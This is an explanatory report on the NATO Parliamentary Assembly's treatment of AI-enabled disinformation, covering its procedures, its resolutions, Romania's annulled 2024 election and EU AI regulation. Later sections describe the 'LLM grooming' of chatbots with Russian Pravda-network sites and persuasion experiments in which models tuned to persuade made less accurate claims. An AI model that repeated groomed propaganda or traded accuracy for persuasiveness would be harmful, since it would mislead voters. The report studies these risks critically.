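# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly on AI-enabled disinformation and cognitive warfare

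## What is the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, and what does it mean by disinformation and cognitive warfare?

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which dates from 1955, is a consultative body of legislators from the 32 countries of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of North America and Europe. The whole Assembly meets twice a year, each time in a different country, according to its own account of its structure. Since the late 2010s, its committees have written repeatedly about disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive, and about how artificial intelligence affects it. About 300 parliamentarians attended the latest annual session, in Berlin in November 2026, which opened with a particular focus on resilience against hybrid attacks, according to an agency story in ABC Color, *Comienza la Asamblea Parlamentaria de OTAN con foco en resiliencia*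 (2026). NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, addressed the session on 23 November (NATO, 2026).

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly describes itself as "institutionally separate from NATO" and as a link between the Alliance and national parliaments. A speech to it by NATO's Secretary General does not make it part of NATO. The Assembly can advise, question and publish, but it cannot instruct anyone. Governments take NATO's decisions in the North Atlantic Council.

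### Who sits in the Assembly, and how it makes a text

Under the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021), each national parliament chooses delegates from its own members. A delegation must reflect the political balance of its parliament, and no member of a government may belong to one. Delegations therefore include both opposition politicians and government supporters. Delegates vote as individuals, and what they say does not bind their governments or parliaments. The number of seats depends roughly on the country's size. In 2021 the United States had 36, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom had 18 each, and the smallest members had three, for a total of 269. By the Assembly's count, the total is now 281 with Finland and Sweden in NATO, and around 100 legislators from partner countries also attend. Delegates from associate countries may speak and propose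 amendments but not vote.

Committees do most of the Assembly's work. A committee elects a rapporteur, the one legislator responsible for a report, who drafts it with help from the Assembly's secretariat. Officials and outside experts brief the committee, and members sometimes travel to learn first-hand, according to the NATO Association of Canada, a non-governmental group. The committee discusses the draft at the spring session, and the rapporteur revises it. In the autumn, the committee debates amendments and then adopts the report, rejects it or merely takes note of it. The whole Assembly does not vote on reports, only on the short texts of recommendations that often accompany them. These texts need a committee's approval and then a simple majority in plenary, the meeting of all members, where a tie defeats them.

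Resolution 498, the Assembly's 2025 text on foreign interference, took this route. Dimitrios Kairidis, a Greek legislator, was rapporteur for the resolution and a supporting report on election cybersecurity. The Committee on Democracy and Security discussed the draft report in Dayton, Ohio, in May 2025, and the plenary adopted the resolution in Ljubljana on 13 October.

It is easy to overlook whether a text is still a draft. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's press release from Dayton was titled *NATO Assembly calls for decisive action on cyberattacks and disinformation, stronger partnerships* (2025), but the reports behind it were still drafts. Until a committee adopts them in the autumn, drafts "represent only the views of the Rapporteur", according to the Assembly.

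None of the Assembly's texts has legal force. They differ in who stands behind them and whom they address.

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Committee report | One committee | No formal addressee; it is a briefing paper for legislators |
| Resolution | A committee, then the whole Assembly | Governments and parliaments of NATO countries, some partner countries, international organisations |
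| Declaration | The whole Assembly directly, once its steering body (the Standing Committee) has approved | Usually governments and parliaments, or national leaders before a NATO summit |
| Recommendation | A committee, then the whole Assembly | The North Atlantic Council, from which the Assembly expects a reply |

The last row matters less than it seems to, because the Assembly's collections for 2024 and 2025 contain only declarations and resolutions, even though the Assembly calls them "policy recommendations". So the Assembly did not use the one form that the rules tie to an answer from the Council in either year. The NATO Association of Canada notes that NATO's Secretary General does respond in writing. That response does not commit any government to anything.

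The Assembly presents its adopted reports and resolutions as the collective voice of the member parliaments. That is a fair description of resolutions, although delegates vote as individuals, but it overstates the standing of reports. A factual claim about AI in a report by the Committee on Democracy and Security has only the endorsement of that committee, which had 40 guaranteed seats in 2021, seven of them American.

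Three of the five committees deal with the subject. The Committee on Democracy and Security writes most of the texts on disinformation. It was called the Committee on the Civil Dimension of Security until its name changed, by May 2021, and its document numbers have kept the initials CDS. The Political Committee is involved through its campaign for a Centre for Democratic Resilience, which the Assembly wants NATO to set up at its headquarters. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Selected Documents* includes, among the texts behind that idea, a 2019 report for the committee by the American congressman Gerald Connolly. The Science and Technology Committee covers AI, mostly its military uses.

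### Disinformation, interference, hybrid threats and deepfakes

The Assembly uses "disinformation", "foreign interference" and "hybrid tactics" throughout Resolution 498 but does not define them. Their usual meanings overlap. Foreign interference is covert or deceptive action by a foreign state or its proxies to sway another country's politics. Hybrid threats combine hostile acts short of open war, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

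Suppose that two days before an election, a recording circulates in which a candidate seems to promise a donor a ministry. Someone made it with a voice-cloning program, so it is a deepfake. Whoever posted it wanted voters to believe it, so it is also disinformation. If a comedian had posted it with a clear label, it would be only a deepfake. The recording counts as foreign interference if a foreign intelligence service paid for it, but not if a local party worker acted alone. If the same foreign service also attacks the electoral commission's servers and damages a power line that week, the recording is part of a hybrid campaign.

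Interference does not require a falsehood. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a separate body from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, has warned of interference that is "intentional, covert and manipulative". In one form that PACE (2025) identified, Russian oligarchs living in Europe use their assets to put political and financial pressure on states. Fact-checkers cannot counter this because there is no false claim to check.

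In September 2026, members of the European Parliament backed a report on hybrid operations. These often look like isolated incidents and stay below the threshold of armed conflict, which makes it hard to see the pattern and establish who is responsible, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge NATO cooperation amid covert Russian attacks targeting Europe* (2026).

### What NATO means by cognitive warfare

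"Cognitive warfare" is a term from military planning. In 2020 the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the Alliance for future wars, began to explore it as a new form of warfare. The Hub suggested that NATO add a "human domain" to the five in which it plans operations: sea, land, air, space and cyberspace. NATO still recognises only those five, and *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 research report from its Chief Scientist, instead describes cognition as a dimension that cuts across all of them.

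That report offers several definitions, which suggests the idea is still unsettled. The most official comes from Allied Command Transformation, which describes cognitive warfare as the fight for cognitive superiority, consisting of coordinated military and non-military activities "designed to gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage". In other words, each side tries to understand the situation and make decisions better than the other, and to undermine the other's ability to do the same. This happens in peacetime as well as war.

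The Chief Scientist's researchers say an attacker may try to influence individuals' attitudes and decisions, trust within and between groups, or a whole society's attachment to democratic rules. The targets include soldiers, civilians and "artificial cognition", meaning the machines to which people increasingly hand over their thinking. As a recent example, the researchers cite Russia's use of conflicting narratives and false-flag incidents to unsettle other countries' decisions before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Such stories can succeed without convincing anyone if they delay decision-makers or leave them unsure what to believe.

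NATO's older tools for influencing minds include psychological operations, in which planners choose an approved audience and a specific objective. Cognitive warfare, as the researchers describe it, may have neither. An attacker can use any means, including advances in neurobiology and biotechnology. The attacker may not know how people's behaviour will change, and may want only chaos.

A claim is disinformation if it is false or misleading and the person spreading it means to deceive. Cognitive warfare is instead defined by the effect someone seeks on how people think and decide. Disinformation is one way to pursue that effect, and releasing accurate information at a damaging moment could be another. If the means can be anything and even the attacker may not know the outcome, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a campaign was *not* cognitive warfare, or that it had failed.

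NATO's own writers draw the line between disinformation and cognitive warfare in different places. An article in The Three Swords (2025), the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes "cognitive attacks" as orchestrated information activities with hostile intent. This definition is much closer to ordinary disinformation and leaves out the neurobiology. It is also somewhat unclear who does the attacking. The Chief Scientist's report presents its studies as purely defensive, but in the foreword Chief Scientist Steen Søndergaard urges investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare. Both publications carry disclaimers that they do not give NATO's official position.

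### The Assembly's choice of words

The word "cognitive" does not appear in Resolution 498, in the two declarations in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025), or in that year's resolutions on deterrence, economic security, the Western Balkans and Ukraine. The Assembly lists five recent texts on democratic resilience, its term for the ability of institutions and citizens to withstand interference and keep functioning democratically. Their titles refer to disinformation, foreign interference and digital threats, but none includes the word "cognitive".

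The five texts do not present the human mind as the thing under attack and the thing to defend. Discomfort with military language cannot be the reason, because the Assembly refers to "hybrid warfare" in Resolution 498, and one of the five texts, by the Belgian legislator Rodrigue Demeuse, is titled *The Russian War on Truth*. Resolution 498 contains no explanation for the omission, which may be a decision of principle or simply the habit of a committee that has always dealt with the civilian side of security.

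Describing the problem as foreign interference makes it one that electoral commissions, courts, regulators, schools and police can work on, and the Assembly states in Resolution 498 that these areas remain "primarily national prerogatives". A contest for cognitive superiority would be more naturally a task for military commands. The narrower term also fits better with free speech, which the same resolution insists any response must uphold. A government trying to stop covert foreign action has a target outside its own public, but to protect its citizens' cognition it has to take some view of how they ought to think. The drawback is that the term only partly covers home-grown disinformation, however much harm it does.

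Some people outside the Assembly want NATO to go further. Kolga (2025), the director of the Canadian monitoring group DisinfoWatch, argued that the Alliance should formally recognise information and cognitive warfare as operational domains and count spending on them towards the target of 5% of GDP that its members were then about to adopt. In Resolution 498, the Assembly asks governments to spend part of the 1.5% of GDP already meant for wider security investments on resilience to interference, but does not ask NATO to recognise the new domains.

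Readers should keep the terms "disinformation" and "cognitive warfare" separate when weighing the evidence. A count of deepfakes in an election campaign, for example, is some evidence about disinformation but very little about whether anyone has gained a cognitive advantage.

### How AI entered the Assembly's work

The Assembly's interest in AI grew out of its work on social media. Its list of 2017 reports includes *Social Media Revolution: Political and Security Implications*, for which Jane Cordy, a Canadian legislator, was rapporteur. The Assembly then turned from the platforms to the people exploiting them. Committee reports in 2018 covered Russian hybrid threats and election meddling, and that year the plenary adopted Resolution 445, on updating the responses to Russia's hybrid tactics (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2019). In 2021 Linda Sánchez, a member of the US House of Representatives,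 followed with a report on disinformation.

In 2024 the Science and Technology Committee produced a report and a resolution devoted to AI, both about its military use. In Resolution 495, published in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024), the Assembly calls for common standards so that allied systems can work together, an international convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons, and human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution does not mention disinformation, though it does ask governments to explain to the public how their armed forces use AI, so as to prevent mistrust. A Political Committee resolution adopted the same day lists both disinformation and "disruptive technologies" as emerging threats but does not connect them.

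The Assembly made the connection a year later in Resolution 498, where it expresses concern that authoritarian regimes misuse AI and social media to increase the "scale, speed and impact" of their interference. On that view, AI makes existing campaigns bigger and faster without changing what they are.

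## What do the reports say AI adds to disinformation and election interference?

Resolution 498 is too short to back up its claim about the scale, speed and impact of AI-assisted interference. Three reports to the Committee on Democracy and Security make the case more fully. The first, from 2023, covers Russia. The other two, from 2025, cover China and the cybersecurity of elections.

### What the rapporteurs warned of

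The committee adopted Rodrigue Demeuse's *The Russian War on Truth* in Copenhagen in October 2023, according to Canada's delegation to the Assembly. The report's online summary describes a threat that predates AI. The Kremlin and its supporters try to blur "the distinction between reality and fiction", and so to deepen divisions and destabilise Allied and partner countries. Such a campaign needs many stories, which don't have to agree with one another, and AI makes them easy to produce.

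Demeuse's report dates from before the 2024 elections, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, which limits what it can show. At the same Copenhagen meeting, Flemming Splidsboel Hansen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, warned that authoritarian states' disinformation software was becoming increasingly sophisticated.

By 2025, the Assembly's discussions of disinformation named AI explicitly. Viviane Teitelbaum, the Belgian rapporteur on China, told the committee in Ljubljana that Beijing had expanded a disinformation effort once aimed at its own population into a global strategy. According to the German delegation's account, the Deutscher Bundestag's *71. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2026), China was now using state media, social platforms and AI tools to spread false stories that weaken trust in institutions. In the press release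 on the May draft, Teitelbaum attributed the spread of Chinese disinformation "further and faster than ever before" to new technology, infiltration of local media and growing cooperation with Russia.

Outside evidence supports the part about AI better than the part about Russia. According to China Observers, the EU's diplomatic service has found that Chinese operators use AI to produce content, to hide the links between a network and the state, and to strengthen "information laundering", in which a message passes through a chain of outlets until its origin is no longer visible. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts, has begun to post AI-assisted impersonation videos and cartoons. An EU report of March 2025 described the overlap between Russian and Chinese messaging as "largely opportunistic", according to Fortune (2025). Both countries blamed NATO for escalation in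 the month that marked 1,000 days of full-scale war in Ukraine, but two governments with the same opponent could do that without coordinating.

Spreading disinformation "further and faster" does not mean that more people pay attention to it. When Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts linked to Spamouflage in August 2023, it said the network had struggled to reach anyone outside its own fake accounts. AI-made cartoons may have helped the network reach more people since then, but the amount of content it produces would not be enough to show that.

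Dimitrios Kairidis was concerned mainly with election systems and the people involved in them. *Democracy Under Digital Threat* (Kairidis, 2025) counts parties, candidates, media and civil society among the actors whose exposure puts democracy at risk. The underlying problem, in a remark that the NATO Parliamentary Assembly quoted, is that elections "increasingly rely on information and communication technologies", which attackers can exploit. Neither of the Assembly's two press releases on this work connects AI with elections. In Ljubljana, Kairidis spoke only of "new technologies". Dominika Hajdu, a guest from the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, explicitly warned that Russian and Chinese actors could exploit deepfakes.

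The committee adopted both 2025 reports unanimously, but the American delegation was absent because the US government shutdown had prevented it from travelling. We therefore can't infer from the vote whether American legislators agreed with the reports' assessment.

### How an AI-assisted operation runs

A disinformation operation first needs content, including articles, translations, and images or voices to accompany them. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) examines how AI changed this work at DCWeekly, a site with links to Russia that looked like an American news outlet. In September 2023, its operators began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from elsewhere with a chosen slant. Daily output more than doubled and the range of subjects widened, while readers in a survey experiment found the articles about as persuasive as before. The increase in output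 is good evidence for the "scale" in the Assembly's phrase.

Operators then need people, or accounts that look like people, to spread the content. Samaha, citing a joint statement that American, Canadian and Dutch agencies issued in July 2024, reports that affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used a program called Meliorator for this. The program created fictitious citizens of countries such as Germany, Ukraine and the United States. Its terms for these identities and their actions were "souls" and "thoughts". The US Justice Department acted against 968 accounts on X in the case. That is a small number for a platform of X's size, and the agencies had found the program operating only there.

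The content then reaches real users only if a platform's recommendation algorithm picks it up or a well-known person shares it. Operators can try to fool the algorithm with coordinated comments, or pay influencers to share the material. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the think tank Chatham House, told the committee that Russia was putting more of its effort into private channels, where researchers find activity much harder to measure.

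When the rapporteurs turn to the effect on voters, they write about what attackers intend. Demeuse's summary describes what the Kremlin and its supporters "seek" to do, Teitelbaum wrote of what Chinese disinformation "aims" to do, and Kairidis of what malicious actors "seek". Investigators have caught operations making and spreading content with AI, but these statements infer the effect from the attackers' intentions, which the attackers may not achieve.

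AI can also aid cyberattacks on elections. A language model can help an attacker write a deceptive email to an election official or look for a flaw in a server. The attacker may then steal data, block a results page or leak a document. These attacks can support a disinformation campaign, because a site that crashes on election night makes a false story of fraud easier to believe.

### Romania's annulled election

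Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who ran as an independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified a set of intelligence files, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court cancelled the whole election. According to the Central European Times, this was the first time an EU country had annulled a national vote over foreign interference. Romanians voted again on 4 and 18 May 2025 (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Digital threats, disinformation and fundamental freedoms among key concerns of election observers*, 2025) and elected Nicușor Dan.

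The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. The intelligence services also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, and stolen passwords for those systems had appeared on criminal forums. BISI's *Invisible Influence* lists the stolen passwords among several elements of the interference, along with campaigns on TikTok and Telegram. None of this changed the vote count, and the recount had found no reason to reject the result. The court cancelled the election because of how the campaign had been fought.

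In February 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, studied the TikTok campaign. It described waves of near-identical comments that pushed videos up in the app's recommendations, and influencers paid to promote a description of the ideal president that matched Georgescu. It is therefore fairly well established that someone manipulated TikTok in Georgescu's favour.

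Who was behind it is less clear. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns. The party apparently did not want to help Georgescu, and others may have hijacked its campaign. The Romanian government publicly blamed Russia in July 2025, and NATO, the EU and Britain issued statements that month about Russian cyberattacks and manipulation in Europe. President Dan urged doubters to read the statements, but said the state must also present new evidence about 2024 as investigators uncover it, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian president*. Russia has denied interfering, according to *Romania president* (2025). In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial, though chiefly over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment rather than over who ran the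 accounts.

Two official texts give AI a prominent role. The Constitutional Court cited the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" along with undeclared funding. PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly, blamed the disruption on the manipulation of digital technology and AI from abroad. Neither phrase distinguishes the role of AI from that of other digital technology. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, so "manipulation of AI" could mean manipulating that system with ordinary comments typed by people. BISI lists AI-generated content as one means among several. By September 2025, a draft resolution for PACE, Bulai (2025), in *Russia*, listed social media manipulation, vote buying and cyberattacks in Romania and Moldova.

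The Romanian case is strong evidence that a hidden campaign can exploit a platform, but weak evidence about generative AI, because paid influencers and coordinated comments would explain most of what investigators have described. The files contain no estimate of how many votes the campaign changed, and Georgescu also had real supporters, many of them angry with the governing parties. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, and that the effect of online campaigning on a result is hard to prove.

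### How well AI persuades

In December 2025 two large studies measured how far an AI system can move a person's opinion, which the Romanian files could not show. Both tested conversations with AI rather than the fake accounts and deepfakes that worry the Assembly.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their views afterwards with those of a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. Models were most persuasive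 when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

In the weeks before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Nature, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect is roughly four times what researchers had measured for political advertisements in earlier US campaigns. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

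These numbers are large for research on political persuasion, where most interventions do very little. They do not mean that a foreign state could shift a tenth of the electorate, because a point on an attitude scale is not a percentage point of the vote. The participants had also agreed to talk politics with a machine for several minutes. Few voters would do that with an unknown bot during a campaign, when the other side is also making its case. Still, small effects can decide a close race. In Romania's first round, fewer than 3,000 votes separated the third-place candidate from the second, who qualified for the run-off. Both studies also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they may understate what newer ones can do.

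The Assembly lists scale and speed before "impact", but these results suggest that impact deserves more attention than the rapporteurs gave it. An AI system that argues well with one voter at a time works more by persuading individuals, as a canvasser does, than by producing large amounts of material.

### Russian claims in chatbot answers

A foreign state might be able to spread its claims through the chatbots people already use, without needing its own bot. One suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone reads the sites, so researchers suspect they are meant to be picked up by software that collects text for AI models. This tactic is known as "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

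NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and Sydorova (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a much lower rate. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to debunk it. Most of those references were on obscure topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. They think the cause is a gap in the available information, which a chatbot fills with whatever it finds, and they see little sign of successful grooming.

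Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard included leading questions and prompts like those a propagandist might write, which shows how a chatbot behaves under pressure. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, although four chatbots and 416 answers are a small sample for estimating a general rate. Neither study measured whether anyone believed the answers.

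### Harm without a changed result

The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, an intergovernmental body in Helsinki that works with the EU and NATO, has judged that interference in recent elections had very little success. This judgment does not fit well with the alarm in the Assembly's texts, at least if success means changing who wins.

Asked about Russian interference in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, Giles told the committee that Moscow had wanted to sow discord rather than secure a particular result. Kairidis's emphasis on public trust also implies that interference can succeed without deciding the result, and Romania is the best example. Whoever ran the TikTok campaign there, Georgescu never took office, but millions of people saw a court throw out their votes on evidence they could not fully inspect. The annulment then divided the allies. In February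 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked it in a speech in Munich as the work of a government afraid of its own voters.

Deepfakes can also do damage when nobody believes them. Once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician can dismiss a real one, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* with more than 15,000 Americans. Falsely claiming that a scandal was misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about it, but generally not when they had seen video. This suggests that people still trusted video to some extent, though the experiments predate the most convincing AI video.

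Almost anything can seem to confirm the argument from trust. According to Aspen Institute Germany, about 68% of EU citizens said in one survey that they had come across disinformation or fake news in the previous week, and the figure was above 80% in Hungary, Bulgaria and Estonia. These figures measure what people think they saw. Some will have seen a foreign campaign, some a story they disliked, and some may be on the lookout because politicians keep warning them. If the warnings themselves lower trust, a survey would record that as damage too, and the Assembly could not use it to determine how much of the damage Russia caused.

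## What did the Assembly ask governments, parliaments and NATO to do?

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly ends Resolution 498 with twelve requests, lettered (a) to (l) under clause 15. It addresses all of them to "Allied Governments and Parliaments and, where appropriate, NATO institutions", without specifying who should act on each. Some requests can only be carried out by one of these bodies. For example, only legislators can pass a law on social media, and only NATO can open a Centre for Democratic Resilience at its headquarters. The first request is for Allies to treat foreign interference as a strategic threat to national and collective security. Most of the others concern civilian work such as running elections, regulating companies and teaching people to judge what they read. The Assembly has met twice since, in Vilnius and Berlin in 2026, so the resolution may not be its most recent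 statement on the subject.

### Attribution, sanctions and money

In clause 15(d), the Assembly asks for better early warning and attribution (working out who is behind an operation), and for "meaningful" sanctions on the perpetrators. A government has to know who was responsible before it can punish them, and that can take a long time. Romania's government took about eight months to blame Russia publicly. The Assembly does not suggest how sure a government should be before it names a culprit, or how much of the evidence it should publish.

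The NATO Parliamentary Assembly had been more direct in Resolution 483, *Protecting allied democracies and partners from disinformation*, which the plenary adopted in Copenhagen on 9 October 2023. It asked Allies to attribute campaigns clearly wherever possible. The 2025 wording is about the *capability* to attribute, so a government could satisfy it by giving its intelligence service better tools while telling the public nothing.

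Some perpetrators are private companies, rather than foreign officials, that sell election interference as a service. The European Parliament (2026) included them in a briefing on threats to election infrastructure. Sanctions probably work better on a company with European customers and bank accounts than on an intelligence officer who stays in Moscow.

Declaration 496, which the Assembly adopted in Dayton on 26 May 2025, had already urged the leaders about to meet in The Hague to agree a revised strategy against hybrid warfare that would impose costs on Russia and other authoritarian powers. It also urged them to step up efforts against information manipulation and to put out "an accurate and credible narrative" of NATO's commitment to freedom, security and democracy. None of its 32 requests mentions AI, although one refers to disinformation on social media. The Assembly evidently did not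 yet think it had to raise AI-enabled disinformation with presidents and prime ministers.

The Assembly's funding request is easy to satisfy because, in clause 15(b), it asks for only "a portion" of the 1.5% of GDP that Allies pledged in The Hague. In Resolution 499, adopted the same day, the Assembly lists the uses of the 1.5%: critical infrastructure, cyber networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and the defence industry. Work against interference would have to compete with all of these for funding. In a country with a GDP of €500 billion, the 1.5% comes to €7.5 billion a year. The government could meet the request by giving €1 million of that to a fact-checking group and spending the rest on bridges and cables.

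### Protecting elections

Resolution 498 makes two requests on elections. In clause 15(e), the Assembly asks Allies to strengthen electoral defences, particularly against cyberattacks. In clause 15(i), it asks them to consider counting core democratic institutions and processes as critical infrastructure and adding democratic resilience to NATO's baseline requirements for national resilience. Those requirements date from 2016 and cover seven things a country must keep going in a crisis, including energy, transport, communications, and food and water. They include continuity of government but not free elections.

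The resolution asks Allies to "consider" designating "core democratic institutions and processes" as critical. This is weaker than what the rapporteur, Dimitrios Kairidis, first proposed. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's account, his May 2025 draft report on election cybersecurity said Allies must designate core election infrastructure as critical. The resolution's wording covers more, however, since it could include a parliament or a court as well as a voter register.

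Designation mainly changes who gets help and how quickly. When the United States designated its election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, state and local election offices got priority for federal cybersecurity help but kept control of their elections. Similar help might have been useful against the cyberattacks in Romania, but it would have done nothing about the TikTok campaign.

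In June 2026 a European Parliament committee also proposed classifying electoral infrastructure as critical, acting against malicious deepfakes and distinguishing more clearly between synthetic and authentic content, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing examines whether to classify electoral infrastructure as critical in light of the European Commission's plan for protecting democracy, *European Democracy Shield* (2025), which came out a month after Resolution 498.

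Kairidis's draft also recommended comprehensive assessments and contingency plans, but the resolution included neither. The plans seem the more serious omission. If a fake recording of a candidate appears two days before a vote, someone has to decide who will examine it, who will speak to the public, and what they can say without appearing to take sides. Those decisions are much easier to defend if the parties agreed on the procedure before anyone knew which candidate it would help.

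Viviane Teitelbaum's draft on China recommended monitoring, proactive communication, public education and legislation to stop disinformation spreading. Resolution 498 contains similar requests for all of these except proactive communication. In 2023 the Assembly had asked for something close to it, urging governments to refute dangerous false stories promptly while taking care not to give them more publicity.

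### Foreign funding and media literacy

In clause 15(h), the Assembly asks for more transparency about foreign funding of political parties, media outlets, academic institutions and civil society, which can serve as interference without any false claim being made. Hidden payments were a large part of the Romanian case. EU rules that took effect on 10 October 2025, three days before the Assembly voted, go further than disclosure by banning political advertising paid for from outside the EU in the three months before an election.

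Funding rules are also a well-known way to silence critics. In 2024, Georgia's parliament passed a law on the "transparency of foreign influence" requiring media and civil society groups to register as serving a foreign power if more than a fifth of their money came from abroad. The Assembly noted Georgia's "accelerated process of democratic decline" in Declaration 496. But clause 15(h) would be hard to use against such a law, because the clause names the same kinds of organisation and has no safeguard of its own.

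A European Parliament committee handled this more carefully. According to the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), members removed wording that focused only on civil society and asked for transparency about the funding of interest representation in general. In their report, they also warned about anti-democratic governments that use foreign-agent laws to restrict civil society.

Media literacy is much less controversial, and the Assembly asks for it twice, in clauses 15(f) and 15(l). The second request covers citizens of all ages, through schools and lifelong learning.

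### From encouraging platforms to regulating them

The two resolutions have a good deal in common, but they differ most on technology.

| Subject | Resolution 483 (2023) | Resolution 498 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Assess and prevent its negative impact in disinformation campaigns | Regulate it to prevent misuse in hostile information operations |
| Social media | Encourage platforms to improve advertising, moderation and algorithms | Regulate platforms for the same purpose as AI |
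| False stories | Refute them promptly without adding to their visibility | No request |
| Quality media | Increase support | No request for support |
| Elections | No specific request | Strengthen defences; consider critical status for democratic institutions |
| Foreign funding | No request | Strengthen transparency rules |
| Free speech | Guarantee respect for it when legislating | Protect it "adequately" when regulating |

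The Assembly's 2023 request on AI was the last of thirteen and looks like a late addition. The Italian translation published with the English text supports this, because its list ends with a full stop after the twelfth item and the AI clause follows in a different grammatical form. By 2025, AI had moved into the main request on technology, and the verb had changed to "regulate". The change for social media companies was greater, from encouragement to binding rules.

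The Assembly also shifted its attention abroad. In Resolution 483 it expressed concern about disinformation from non-state actors, including some within Allied societies. The preamble to Resolution 498 focuses on authoritarian states, their proxies and terrorist groups. That focus should make the newer resolution safer for domestic debate, but its requests follow it less consistently. In clause 15(e) the Assembly asks for stronger laws against "foreign influence and disinformation". "Influence" is broader than "interference" and could cover an embassy's newsletter or a foreign professor's lecture. The request on AI does not include the word "foreign".

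### What clause 15(g) could mean in law

Clause 15(g) is the most important request for AI. In it, the Assembly asks Allies to regulate "established and emerging technologies", particularly social media platforms and AI, to prevent their misuse in hostile information operations, while protecting freedom of speech and promoting transparency and accountability.

A legislator turning this into a bill would have to make nearly all the decisions. "Artificial intelligence" could mean a voice-cloning program, a chatbot, the software behind a network of fake accounts, or the system that picks the next video on TikTok. A duty could fall on the company that built the system, the person using it, or the platform where the result appears. Who bears the duty matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer has little control over how people use them. The Assembly does not say who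 should enforce the rules, what the penalties should be, or who decides that an information operation is "hostile".

EU law gives some idea of how governments could respond. Under the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, companies that provide generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, other than for private, non-professional purposes, must disclose that it is artificial. Satire and fiction need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

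The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market six more months to add the machine-readable marks, but proposed no delay for disclosing deepfakes.

The Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms instead. It has applied since August 2023 to the first group of very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since 17 February 2024 to other online services. The very large platforms must assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, and then reduce the risks. Marking deepfakes prominently is one of the measures the law suggests. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. EU governments may not require platforms to monitor everything users post.

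Under the AI Act, a campaign consultant who made the fake recording of a candidate promising a donor a ministry would have to label it. A comedian could use a lighter label, and a student who made it for fun would not have to label it at all. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the law, and no regulator could fine it. Labelling therefore constrains the people least likely to run a hostile operation. Detectable marks from the generator could still help a platform spot the recording, but someone determined could remove them or use a generator that adds none.

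The Digital Services Act is more relevant to what happened in Romania, because it requires platforms to deal with coordinated manipulation whether or not AI is involved. But TikTok already had these duties in November 2024, so such a law does not guarantee the prevention the Assembly asks for. The duties also do not cover private messages, the channel Keir Giles had warned the committee about.

Neither law is well suited to persuasion by chatbots. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but participants in the two large experiments on AI persuasion had agreed to talk to one, and their opinions shifted anyway.

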